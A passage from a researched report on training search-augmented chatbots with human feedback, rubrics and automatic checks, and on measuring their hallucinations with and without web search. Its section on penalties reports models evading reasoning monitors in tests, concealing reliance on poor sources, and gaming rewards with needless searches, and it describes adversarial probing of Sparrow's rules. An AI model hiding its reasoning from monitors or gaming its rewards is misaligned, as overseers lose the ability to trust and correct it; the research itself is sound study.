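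WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. On the same measures, the most truthful version of GPT-3 had scored 58% and 21%, and the human participant 94% and 87%. The improvement in the second measure is more important because GPT-3 had reached its 58% with a prompt that encouraged caution, which made it reply "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions in OpenAI's tests. WebGPT almost always tried to answer. Larger versions of WebGPT also gave more answers that were both true and informative, whereas larger versions of GPT-3 had not.

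The selection of questions put GPT-3 at only a slight disadvantage with this prompt. Its average truth score was 0.595 on the questions that Lin and colleagues had not tested in advance, compared with 0.586 overall. OpenAI also cut WebGPT's answers to roughly two sentences. This left about 3% of them empty, and these counted as truthful. The cut may also have removed qualifications that came later in an answer.

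The human participant could use the internet, with a suggested limit of two minutes per question. WebGPT was 19 percentage points less truthful than this person. Since both had web access, the gap must come from how each searched, chose sources and judged what they read.

### Where WebGPT failed

One of WebGPT's weaknesses was its choice of sources. It answered a question about breaking a mirror sensibly, warning that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry if you did it on purpose. But it relied on a highly unreliable source when it claimed that a wish can come true by the power of thought. The likely reason is distribution shift, since the contractors had few chances to teach the system what to do when many web pages support a false belief.

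To test WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, Nakano and colleagues wrote 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, with a sceptical, a neutral and a believing version for each topic. The neutral question about the moon landing was when it happened, and the believing one was why the government faked it. The believing versions tended to get more inaccurate answers. However, WebGPT rejected the mistaken beliefs more often than it endorsed them, and the researchers found no clear sign that phrasing changed this. The experiment had too few questions to be more than suggestive.

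Some assumptions came from the system itself. The researchers asked the copying model 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. The answer the reward model ranked highest acknowledged variety, but only by saying that there is no typical *American* wedding. Choosing the best of 64 answers cannot correct a bias that nearly all of them share, especially if the judges share it.

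The hardest errors to measure were the small ones WebGPT made when paraphrasing or combining sources. Nakano and colleagues believed that it hallucinated less than GPT-3 on the Reddit questions, but they did not test this directly because such errors were so hard for the contractors to spot. They relied instead on earlier research on search-equipped models and on WebGPT's similar accuracy to the demonstrators. The similar accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because if judges miss subtle errors in everyone's answers, two sources that differ in accuracy will tend to look equal.

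### GopherCite: one answer, one quotation

DeepMind announced GopherCite in March 2022. It was based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In an example from the announcement (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *GopherCite*), both models were asked how many times Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, but 1936 was made up. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage with the correct years.

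*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that answered questions using web pages but did not learn to browse. Software sent the user's question to Google unchanged and gave the model long extracts from the resulting pages. The model wrote an answer followed by a single quotation, which the software restricted to wording that appeared in the source. The model could still quote a misleading or irrelevant passage.

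The researchers gave Gopher a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and asked people to pick out the good ones. About 5,000 of these became the first training set, in place of human demonstrations. To train the reward model, people then judged 33,242 pairs of answers. They decided whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and *supported*, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Then they chose the better answer.

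The two criteria identify different faults. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite's answer was that they are the only fruit that does. The judges marked this as supported, because a quotation backed it up, but not plausible, because it did not explain why. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a poem, GopherCite gave an exact date that its quotation did not contain. The judges marked that answer as plausible but not supported.

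GopherCite's best versions gave answers that were both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, and for 67% of 121 questions from ELI5. Human annotators' reference answers scored 83.5% on the first set. DeepMind's announcement describes the 80% as questions answered "correctly", which slightly overstates the result, because nobody checked the answers against anything but their supporting quotations.

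These experiments isolate the effect of feedback better than WebGPT's did, because every version used the same search engine. On the Google questions, a model trained only on the approved examples scored 50% with its first answer. Picking the best of 64 answers raised this to 80%, but as with WebGPT, the 64 answers drew on more pages than a single answer did. Reinforcement learning gives a fairer comparison, since the model still read and answered only once. It raised the score from 50% to 61% on the Google questions and from 36% to 46% on ELI5. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points, so neither gain is certain on its own, but the score rose on both sets of questions.

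Judges preferred GopherCite's answers to the top Reddit answers only 43% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with WebGPT's 69%, because Menick and colleagues used only Reddit answers that included a link, which are probably better than average. They also used different judges, some of whom based their choice more on how an answer was organised than on what it contained.

### What GopherCite gained by abstaining

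GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model scored its best answer below a threshold. When it answered only 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to the Google questions and more than 80% of its answers to the ELI5 questions were plausible and supported.

Abstaining also loses some good answers. Out of 100 Google questions, the system gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it always answers. If it abstains on 30 of them, it gives about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, losing 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. This is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad answer is more than about 1.3 times the benefit of a good one. The trade is better on ELI5, where abstaining loses about 11 good answers and avoids 19 bad ones.

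The reward model was a better guide to when to abstain than the probabilities that the answering models gave their own answers. Human judgements of finished answers had therefore produced a usable way to flag unreliable answers, even though nobody had trained GopherCite to identify questions it was likely to get wrong. But this method flags answers that lack support, so it may miss popular falsehoods that many sources repeat.

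This weakness was severe on TruthfulQA. Judges found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Gopher without search had been truthful on 31% of the questions, so the trained system with search did worse on that measure, at 22%. GopherCite answered almost every question, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

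Menick and colleagues explain why the format caused some of these errors. A model that must quote a source can correct the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because many pages debunk it, and GopherCite did so. But hardly anyone writes a page to explain that Red Bull does not make wings grow, because that is common sense, so the model has a quotation for the false answer and none for the true one. The judges had instructions to reject any answer they knew to be false, and their comments suggest that they noticed the problem, but they still marked such answers as supported.

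WebGPT scored much higher on the same test, at 54%. Its judges accepted common knowledge as support and considered whether sources were trustworthy, while GopherCite's designers trusted whatever Google returned. WebGPT could also combine several sources. These differences probably explain part of the gap, though the underlying models and the evaluators also differed.

### Sparrow: rules and attempts to break them

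In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot that could decide when to search, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). Its designers started from Chinchilla, a smaller and newer model than Gopher. They wrote 23 rules, each short enough for a judge to apply without further context. Some concerned harm, such as not making threats, and others concerned accuracy, such as not claiming to have a body or not offering financial advice.

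In one job, people read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several possible replies, marking each as plausible or not and checking any search result shown with it. In the other, called *adversarial probing*, they were given one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained one reward model on the preferences and another to estimate the chance that a reply had broken a given rule. They used both models in reinforcement learning and when Sparrow was running.

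For each reply, Sparrow wrote four candidates without searching and four based on different search results, each an extract of about 500 characters. The software then scored all eight:

score = sigmoid(preference score − average preference score) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the estimated probabilities that the reply follows each of the n rules, and the second factor is their geometric mean. If a reply is certain to follow 22 rules but has only a 1% chance of following the 23rd, the factor is still 0.82. A reply can therefore score highest despite almost certainly breaking a rule, if people would like it somewhat better than its rivals.

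When people tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, judges found the reply plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. It gave evidence in 84% of the cases where judges wanted some, so about two-thirds of those cases got a plausible, supported reply. Chinchilla, with the same search tool but only written instructions, scored 70% on both measures, which works out to about half of the cases. Since both systems could search, most of Sparrow's improvement over Chinchilla should come from human feedback.

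Judges did not always prefer the system whose answers were more often supported. On GopherCite's ELI5 questions, they preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's 63% of the time, but rated 54% of Sparrow's answers plausible and supported, against 59% of GopherCite's. GopherCite had scored 67% on the same questions a few months earlier, so results also shift by several points between rounds of judging.

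Unlike the GopherCite team, Glaese and colleagues also checked facts. Some of them used outside sources to research the claims in 100 ordinary conversations, and rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers as true or mostly true. They stress that the questions were not difficult, and that anyone trying to get false answers from Sparrow can easily do so.

Feedback also had side effects. Training on preferences alone made people like the replies much more but also led the model to break more rules. Violations were lowest when training used both the rules and the adversarial conversations. On a test of social stereotypes, reinforcement learning increased bias on questions where the right answer was "I don't know". Glaese and colleagues attribute much of this to the model becoming less likely to abstain. That fits the worry that people who compare answers tend to reward the more definite one.

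Search sometimes made it harder for Sparrow to follow its rules. Training did not reduce violations of the rules on medical advice, legal advice, stereotypes, insults or subtle slights against groups. Glaese and colleagues suggest that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support medical claims or even stereotypes, since they had not blocked forums. They had also collected less feedback on these rules, to protect the people who tried to make Sparrow break them. Many of the people who chose between replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have unknowingly preferred replies that broke them.

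### What the three systems asked of people

| | WebGPT | GopherCite | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 6,209 browsing sessions | None; people selected good answers by the model | None; people selected good replies by the model |
| Main judgement | Which of two long answers is more useful | Which of two answers with a quotation is better | Which of several replies is best |
| Check of evidence | Whether sources or common knowledge support each claim (often optional) | Whether one quotation supports the whole answer | Whether one search extract supports the reply |
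| Trustworthiness of sources | Rated, but often optional | No separate rating | No separate rating |
| Deliberate search for failures | No | No | Yes, one rule at a time |

WebGPT's judges had the hardest job because they had to weigh many claims at once in a long answer with several sources. The reward model received no information about which claims had decided their verdict. GopherCite's judges could be more consistent, partly because Menick and colleagues kept only those who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test cases. But the narrower question they were asked allowed the Red Bull answer to pass.

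Sparrow provides the best evidence that specific questions produce better feedback. Glaese and colleagues had people judge the same conversations for violations of specific rules and for harm in general. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for general harm. Reward models that learned specific rules were also better at detecting violations, even with half the training data. These results concern harm, and judgements of accuracy might not improve as much, because a clearer question does not help a judge who lacks the knowledge to answer it. Glaese and colleagues report that their judges often could not tell whether a statement was faithful to its evidence.

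None of the three projects required the people who gave training feedback to independently check whether an answer was true. Only Sparrow's testers deliberately looked for failures, and they were trying to make it break rules of conduct, not to catch factual mistakes. OpenAI had proposed training on deliberately difficult questions to remedy WebGPT's use of unreliable sources, but none of these experiments tested how well that would improve factual accuracy.

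## Later training experiments with rubrics and automatic checks

WebGPT's contractors spent about ten minutes on each comparison. Newer training methods need far more judgements than people can make at that rate. In *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), the models made 65,536 attempts to answer questions in each training run. Judging those attempts in pairs, at ten minutes a pair, would take about 5,500 hours, roughly 50% longer than all of WebGPT's comparisons.

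In the later experiments, people do most of their work before training starts. They write questions with short, known answers, so that software can mark each of the model's attempts by matching text. When a good answer needs more than a few words, experts write a rubric and a language model checks the answer against it. People also label individual claims as supported or unsupported, which helps developers build automatic fact-checkers. Sparrow's 23 rules were an early step toward these methods. The same amount of human work now covers many more attempts, but one mistake in an answer key or rubric affects every attempt marked with it.

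### How Search-R1 learns to search

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained small open models from the Qwen2.5 family to search without demonstrations. The model receives written instructions to reason first, search if it lacks some knowledge, and then answer. When it writes a query between two specified markers, the software pauses it, runs the query on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the three best-matching passages into the text. The model reasons about these passages, then searches again or answers, with a limit of four actions.

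One test question asked for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. A model trained in a similar way but without search identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Search-R1 looked up the fragrance and found Britney Spears, then looked up her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It already had the answer but ran a third search, on McComb, before giving it.

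The software gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. There is no reward model, so the model cannot exploit a reward model's mistakes. But this only works for questions with short, undisputed answers, and the matching is crude. "McComb, MS" would earn nothing unless the key listed it as an alternative.

A finished attempt contains the model's own writing and the passages that the search engine returned. Reinforcement learning normally changes the probability of all this text, so it would also train the model to write Wikipedia passages. Jin and colleagues therefore excluded the retrieved text from the *loss*, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The model still reads the passages, but training adjusts only how it reasons, searches and answers. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score across seven sets of questions from 34.3%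 to 43.1%.

The results also include the four-way comparison that was missing for WebGPT. These are the average scores for a version of the same model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning | 18.1% | 30.4% |
| With reinforcement learning | 27.1% | 38.5% |

Training alone added 9 points and search alone added about 12. Together they added about 20, nearly the sum, so the two methods seem to fix mostly different errors. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained model got the results of a single search, while the trained one could search several times. The feedback also came from an answer key, so these figures are weak evidence of what training on people's preferences would have added.

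### Which attempts the training reinforces

For its main results, Search-R1 used a form of reinforcement learning that trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. Jin and colleagues also tested a simpler method, called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

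Training makes the model's writing in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Here are four invented attempts at the fragrance question:

| What the model did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the fragrance and the singer, then answered "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | +0.87 |
| Found the page with the singer's birthplace, but answered "Kentwood, Louisiana", where she grew up | 0 | −0.87 |
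| Answered "Houston, Texas" without searching | 0 | −0.87 |
| Guessed "McComb, Mississippi" without searching | 1 | +0.87 |

The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.577, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +0.87 and each wrong one about −0.87. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been +1.5 and the others' −0.5 each, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all four attempts had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

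A reward based only on the final answer reinforces the lucky guess as much as the well-researched answer. It also penalizes the Kentwood attempt, which found the right page and misused it, as much as the attempt that never searched. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-G1* that such a reward also cannot distinguish an answer that relies on the retrieved pages from one the model produced from memory after a pointless search.

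The effect of lucky guesses partly averages out over many attempts. If guessing succeeds one time in twenty and searching succeeds twelve times in twenty, training will reinforce searching far more often, and Jin and colleagues saw their model search more as training went on. Lucky guesses are a more serious problem on hard questions, where few attempts of any kind succeed. Giving a reward of 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" also encourages guessing, as right-or-wrong grading does in benchmarks.

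### Credit for individual searches

Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by giving each search its own credit. After each search, a temporarily frozen copy of the model receives only the question and the documents found so far, and the software measures the probability that the copy assigns to the known answer. A search earns credit if it makes the answer more probable, but it cannot earn any if it returns only documents the model has already retrieved. The copy does not receive the model's reasoning or queries, because the model could then raise its score by writing down likely answers instead of finding better evidence.

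The measure is the average logarithm of the probability of each piece of the answer. In an example from the paper, it starts at −8, rises to −4 after one search, falls to −7 after a distracting second search and stays there after a third. The more successful version of the method credits each search with the change in this measure from just before the search to the end of the attempt. Before rescaling, the first search therefore gets +1, the second −3 and the third 0. The final answer still matters most, because the extra credit can change an advantage by at most 0.2.

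Wang and colleagues tested the method on 51,713 questions from the same seven sets that Jin and colleagues had used. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.6% on average, compared with 37.8% for an otherwise identical model trained only on final answers. With 3-billion-parameter models, the scores were 38.2% and 37.2%, and it would be good to see such a small gain repeated.

Training changed the smaller model's searches more than its score. Before training, the model repeated an identical query on 24% of questions. Training on final answers alone raised this to 42%, because the model learned to use all its permitted searches even when it had nothing new to look up. With credit for individual searches, the figure was 25%. When Wang and colleagues applied this credit only to the words of the query, not to the reasoning behind it, the score fell to 35.3%, below that of the model trained on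 final answers alone.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *PiCA*, instead trained a separate reward model to estimate, after each step, the chance that the attempt would end in a correct answer. The reward for a step is the logarithm of the ratio of the new chance to the old one. A rise from 20% to 50% gives a reward of about 0.92, and a fall from 50% to 40% gives about −0.22. On the same seven sets, their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 39.6%, against a published 32.5% for Search-R1. Using a learned reward again brings back the risk of overoptimisation. The researchers added a growing penalty from the third step onwards, partly to stop the model from collecting rewards for unnecessary searches.

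Credit of this kind affects only future attempts. In *CAFE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the model request criticism during a search, while it can still change course. The same model then acts as the critic, identifying what has gone wrong and suggesting a next step. To teach it this, the researchers had a larger model find the earliest mistake in failed attempts and write the criticism and a better continuation. They kept only the repaired attempts that reached the right answer. After further training with the feedback system, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.5% on the seven sets, compared with 49.7% for training on final answers from the same starting point. The average rate of hallucinated answers fell from 17.6% to 12.6%.

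The gains within each experiment are more informative than the scores. The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 scores 47.7% in the CAFE results but 38.5% in those of Wang and colleagues, so the two methods' respective scores of 52.5% and 42.6% do not show which is better. All these methods also depend on answer keys during training. They get more information out of each known answer, but they cannot learn from a question without a written answer.

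### Rewarding answers that depend on evidence

Cheng and colleagues wanted to reward a model for searching when it needs to and for using what it finds. To test whether an answer depended on the evidence, they deleted the retrieved passages and had the model answer again. If the answer changed, the original had probably relied on those passages. They also checked whether the model could answer without searching. Running both tests on every attempt would take a lot of computation, so they trained small predictors to estimate the results from the model's internal activity, and retrained them as the model changed.

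A correct answer reached by searching earns 1 point plus a bonus proportional to the estimated reliance on the evidence multiplied by the estimated need to search. If reliance is 0.9 and need is 0.8, the product is 0.72. If reliance is the same but need is only 0.1, because the model almost certainly knew the answer already, the product is 0.09. A correct answer without a search earns a bonus that grows with the model's estimated ability to answer unaided, so a lucky guess on an obscure question gets little extra. Searching more than once lowers the score, but any correct answer still scores higher than any wrong one.

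Cheng and colleagues report competitive accuracy on four sets of questions, with fewer searches and answers that depended more on the evidence. However, the deletion test can miss some of this dependence because it leaves the model's written reasoning in place. If the model has already noted that Spears was born in McComb, deleting the page that supplied this fact may not change the answer.

Dependence on evidence can also make a chatbot less reliable. In one evaluation, Cheng and colleagues replaced the crucial fact in a retrieved passage and counted how often the model kept its original, correct answer. They treat a lower number as better because it means the model was using the passage. But a chatbot that changes its answer whenever a page changes will also repeat the errors on that page, so this behaviour is useful only if the search engine finds good sources.

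### Rubrics written by physicians

An answer key is little use for a question like "My father has chest pain, what should I do?" Several answers could be good, and a single answer could contain both vital advice and a dangerous mistake. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, uses rubrics for such questions. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria for judging the next reply.

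Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. The software divides the reply's total points by the most it could earn. In an invented rubric for the chest pain question, a reply might earn 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 3 for using plain language, and lose 8 for recommending a dangerous dose of a drug. A plainly written reply that recommends both the ambulance and the dangerous dose, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, scores (10 + 3 − 8)/18, or 28%. Without the dangerous dose, it would score 72%.

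OpenAI checked the grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its decisions with those of physicians on criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. The grader scored about 0.71 on a measure that averages performance on "met" and "not met" decisions, where 1 is perfect. In five of the seven themes, it agreed with the physicians better than the average physician did. It is therefore about as good as a physician at applying these criteria, though physicians disagree with one another fairly often.

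The same score can serve as a reward. The group formula works with percentages as well as 1s and 0s, so training reinforces replies that meet more of the rubric than the others in their group. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model this way on medical questions. It scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on a single overall rating from an AI judge. A language model wrote the training rubrics with the help of reference answers, so human judgement was involved less directly than in HealthBench.

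Unlike a comparison, a rubric can record that a reply gave the right emergency advice but got the dose wrong. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of. If a reply invents a statistic about heart attacks and no criterion mentions statistics, the invention doesn't lower the score. A long reply also has more chances to meet criteria, so scoring with a rubric can reward padding.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark in the same family. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 60.9%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 58.1%. OpenAI tested its competitors' models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader, so small differences between companies deserve some caution. The scores also aren't accuracy rates, because a reply can lose points for leaving out something useful and can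 score well despite an error that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Rewarding accuracy in long answers

Checking a long answer usually means splitting it into separate claims and looking for evidence on each one. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do all of this. It groups claims about the same subject, searches when it is unsure about any claim in a group, takes short notes and marks each claim as supported or unsupported. Claude Opus 4.8 received the correct labels and wrote 1,447 demonstrations of the checking process as training examples. Twenty human experts inspected a sample of these and approved 98% of it.

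EAVer scored higher than the best earlier checkers that used search, with 73.4 against 70.6 on the VeriFastScore benchmark and 74.1 against 69.3 on FaStFact-Bench, which people had labelled. A score of 100 would mean judging every supported and unsupported claim correctly. EAVer needed only about three searches per answer, while the earlier checker that searched least needed about 16. But it accepted 42% of the unsupported claims on VeriFastScore and 36% on FaStFact-Bench. The same model without this training or any search had accepted about 89% on both.

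Zheng and colleagues tested EAVer as a checker and did not use it to train a chatbot. If someone did, its 42% error rate on unsupported claims could reward the chatbot for making things up. With 1 point for each claim the checker accepts and a half-point penalty for each one it rejects, adding an unsupported claim would earn 0.42 − 0.58 × 0.5 = +0.13 points on average. With a full-point penalty, it would lose 0.16 points on average. Even then, training would tend to favour the kinds of unsupported claim that the checker usually misses.

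Even a perfect checker would not solve everything, because a chatbot can become more accurate by writing less. If an answer makes 20 claims and 16 are true, it is 80% accurate. Cutting it to three of the true claims would make it 100% accurate but leave out the other 13. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that a model rewarded directly for its score from an automatic fact-checker learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers.

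Training with a revised reward that combined accuracy, amount of detail and relevance lowered the share of hallucinated claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks of long answers. The level of detail rose by 23%, and the answers were no less helpful overall. Rewarding accuracy therefore need not reduce detail, provided the reward also covers detail and relevance. However, the automatic measures of accuracy resemble the ones used in training, so part of the gain may come from answers that suit those measures rather than from better accuracy.

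A much cheaper approach uses no fact-checker. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, reward each sentence according to how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. In a sample of 700 sentences they checked by hand, only 24% were correct when the subject and object never appeared together, compared with 81% when the two appeared together at least 20 times. They combined this reward with one for matching the answer key, and used it to train models that answer from memory without searching.

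One of these models, with 3 billion parameters, improved from 30.3% to 37.7% on average across five sets of short factual questions. On a separate set, Fan and colleagues found that the number of facts in its written reasoning rose from 1.54 to 1.70 per response, and the share with supporting evidence rose from 83.7% to 85.0%. The model therefore became slightly more accurate without stating fewer facts. These responses were very short, so the result may not hold for answers of several paragraphs. A competing method, designed to teach models the limits of their knowledge, made one model refuse more questions as training went on without making it more accurate.

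Counting words that appear together ignores how a sentence relates its subject to its object, so "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" can earn the same reward. It could also reward misconceptions, since broken mirrors and bad luck presumably appear together often. Even so, the trained models improved by an average of 9.6 percentage points on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions. The reward for correct final answers probably limited the harm from the word-counting reward.

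### When a penalty could hide the problem

Every reward in these experiments depends on what the software can detect, so a model can raise its score either by behaving better or by making bad behaviour harder to detect. If developers penalised a chatbot for citing poor websites, it might stop using them, or it might keep taking its facts from them but cite a more respectable page.

Developers can look for such behaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but models have some control over this reasoning too. In tests, OpenAI explicitly asked GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring and found its written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The company attributes this to the newer model's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. On complex tasks, the model still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning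 it needed.

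## Tests of the same models with and without web search

Researchers can measure what browsing contributes by giving one model the same questions with and without a search tool. The model's training is the same in both runs, so any large difference in errors should come from the search. Most of the models in these tests are finished products already trained with human feedback, so the results show what search adds to that training, not what search would achieve alone.

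### Citations in law, medicine, research and programming

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, wrote or collected 950 opening questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, scientific research and programming. They chose these fields because mistakes there can have serious consequences and many of the facts are little known. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and a witness wants to testify that the mechanic said the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to say whether the testimony is admissible. After the model answers an opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

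Software samples up to five claims from each answer, looks up the cited sources and reads their full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim fails if its source is wrong or doesn't exist, or if the source doesn't support it. In one failure, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, the benchmark of short factual questions, but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the software instead checks them for packages and functions that don't exist, and fails the whole answer if it finds one.

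Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims by hand. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, and the software agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. The software is accurate enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

These are the failure rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways:

| | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
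|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by a little under a third for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Without search, the smallest version of GPT-5 had a failure rate of 85.1% and the standard version 71.8%, so search made more difference to Opus than a much larger model size made to GPT-5. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models.

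In two of the eight comparisons, the failure rate rose slightly with search, but the increases are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.2's legal failure rate also changed with how long it reasoned, from 28.8% to 33.5% to 25.7%, with no steady trend. But search clearly helped less with law than with medicine. One possible reason is that a question like the mechanic's depends on applying a well-known rule of evidence to unusual facts, which a search engine can't do for the model.

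The failure rates count true claims with bad references as well as false claims. Without search, the model has to cite references from memory, which most experts would also find hard. Some of the improvement with search therefore comes from better citations rather than fewer false claims.

On research questions, search reduced wrong or invented references from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. Claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. So with search, GPT-5.2 usually cited a real paper but, about half the time, attributed something to it that it didn't contain. WebGPT's judges had trouble spotting such errors.

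Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so they may often have written about a paper after seeing only a short extract. Opus cited more encyclopaedic pages and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which Fan and colleagues think probably explains the difference between the two models. If so, part of Opus's advantage comes from choosing sources that are easier to read, which are not always the best authority on a technical question.

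In the three fields with citations, the failure rate rose as conversations got longer. A model's input for each reply includes its earlier answers, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later. In programming, the failure rate fell over the conversation because the follow-up questions tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

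### Errors of fact in long answers

OpenAI has published paired figures that come closer to measuring whether answers are true. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports tests in which several models answered questions from two public collections. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or about particular people, places and things, and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's older model o3 then listed every factual claim in each answer and used a browser to check the claims in batches of ten.

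Search reduced the share of false claims most in the biographies. For gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, the share fell from 3.7% to 1.0%, according to the charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. It fell from 24.2% to 5.7% for o3 and from 37.7% to 5.1% for the smaller o4-mini. The reductions were smaller on broad concepts, from 1.1% to 0.7% for gpt-5-thinking and from 5.9% to 4.5% for o3.

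This is roughly what the theory of missing facts predicts. A biography is full of dates and places that may appear only a few times in the training text, whereas thousands of pages explain a broad concept. The o4-mini results also fit the theory, because it had remembered much less than o3 but made about as few errors once both could search the web. But gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors in biographies without a browser than o3 did with one. Better training can therefore reduce errors more than search does, even for facts that search is good at finding.

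The checker was also an OpenAI model, and it looked for evidence on the same web as the models it was checking, so it may have confirmed errors that they had copied from web pages. This would make the results with search look slightly too good.

OpenAI also reports far lower rates than HalluHard, even for the same model. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing a hallucination rate below 1% in five areas, including legal and regulatory questions. On HalluHard's legal questions, the same model with search failed on 35.6% of claims.

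Both figures can be right, because OpenAI used prompts like those ChatGPT's users send and counted factual errors, while Fan and colleagues used deliberately hard questions and counted claims that the cited source didn't support. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to someone asking an ordinary question about tenancy law, and HalluHard's is more relevant to a lawyer who plans to copy the citations into a court filing.

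The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per response. OpenAI explains in *Introducing GPT-5.2* that the rate per claim is far lower because most responses contain many claims. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a response with ten claims has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one error. In practice, errors probably cluster in responses to harder questions, which would make the share of faulty responses somewhat smaller.

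### Short factual questions

Search has its largest effect on tests like SimpleQA. There, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly without the web and 95.1% with it, so search corrected roughly nine in ten of the answers the model otherwise missed. Fan and colleagues, who quote the 95.1% figure, put the error rate of SimpleQA's answer key at about 3%, so the score can hardly improve further.

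SimpleQA is therefore no longer much use for comparing models that can search, although tests like it still measure how much a model remembers. Google has made a revised version called SimpleQA Verified. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's test results, the company's Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of it correctly, apparently from memory. Even a very strong 2026 model lacks many facts that a search would probably find.

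Google's FACTS suite has separate tests for memory and search. As Hacks/Hackers reports in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, these were three leading models' scores:

| | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
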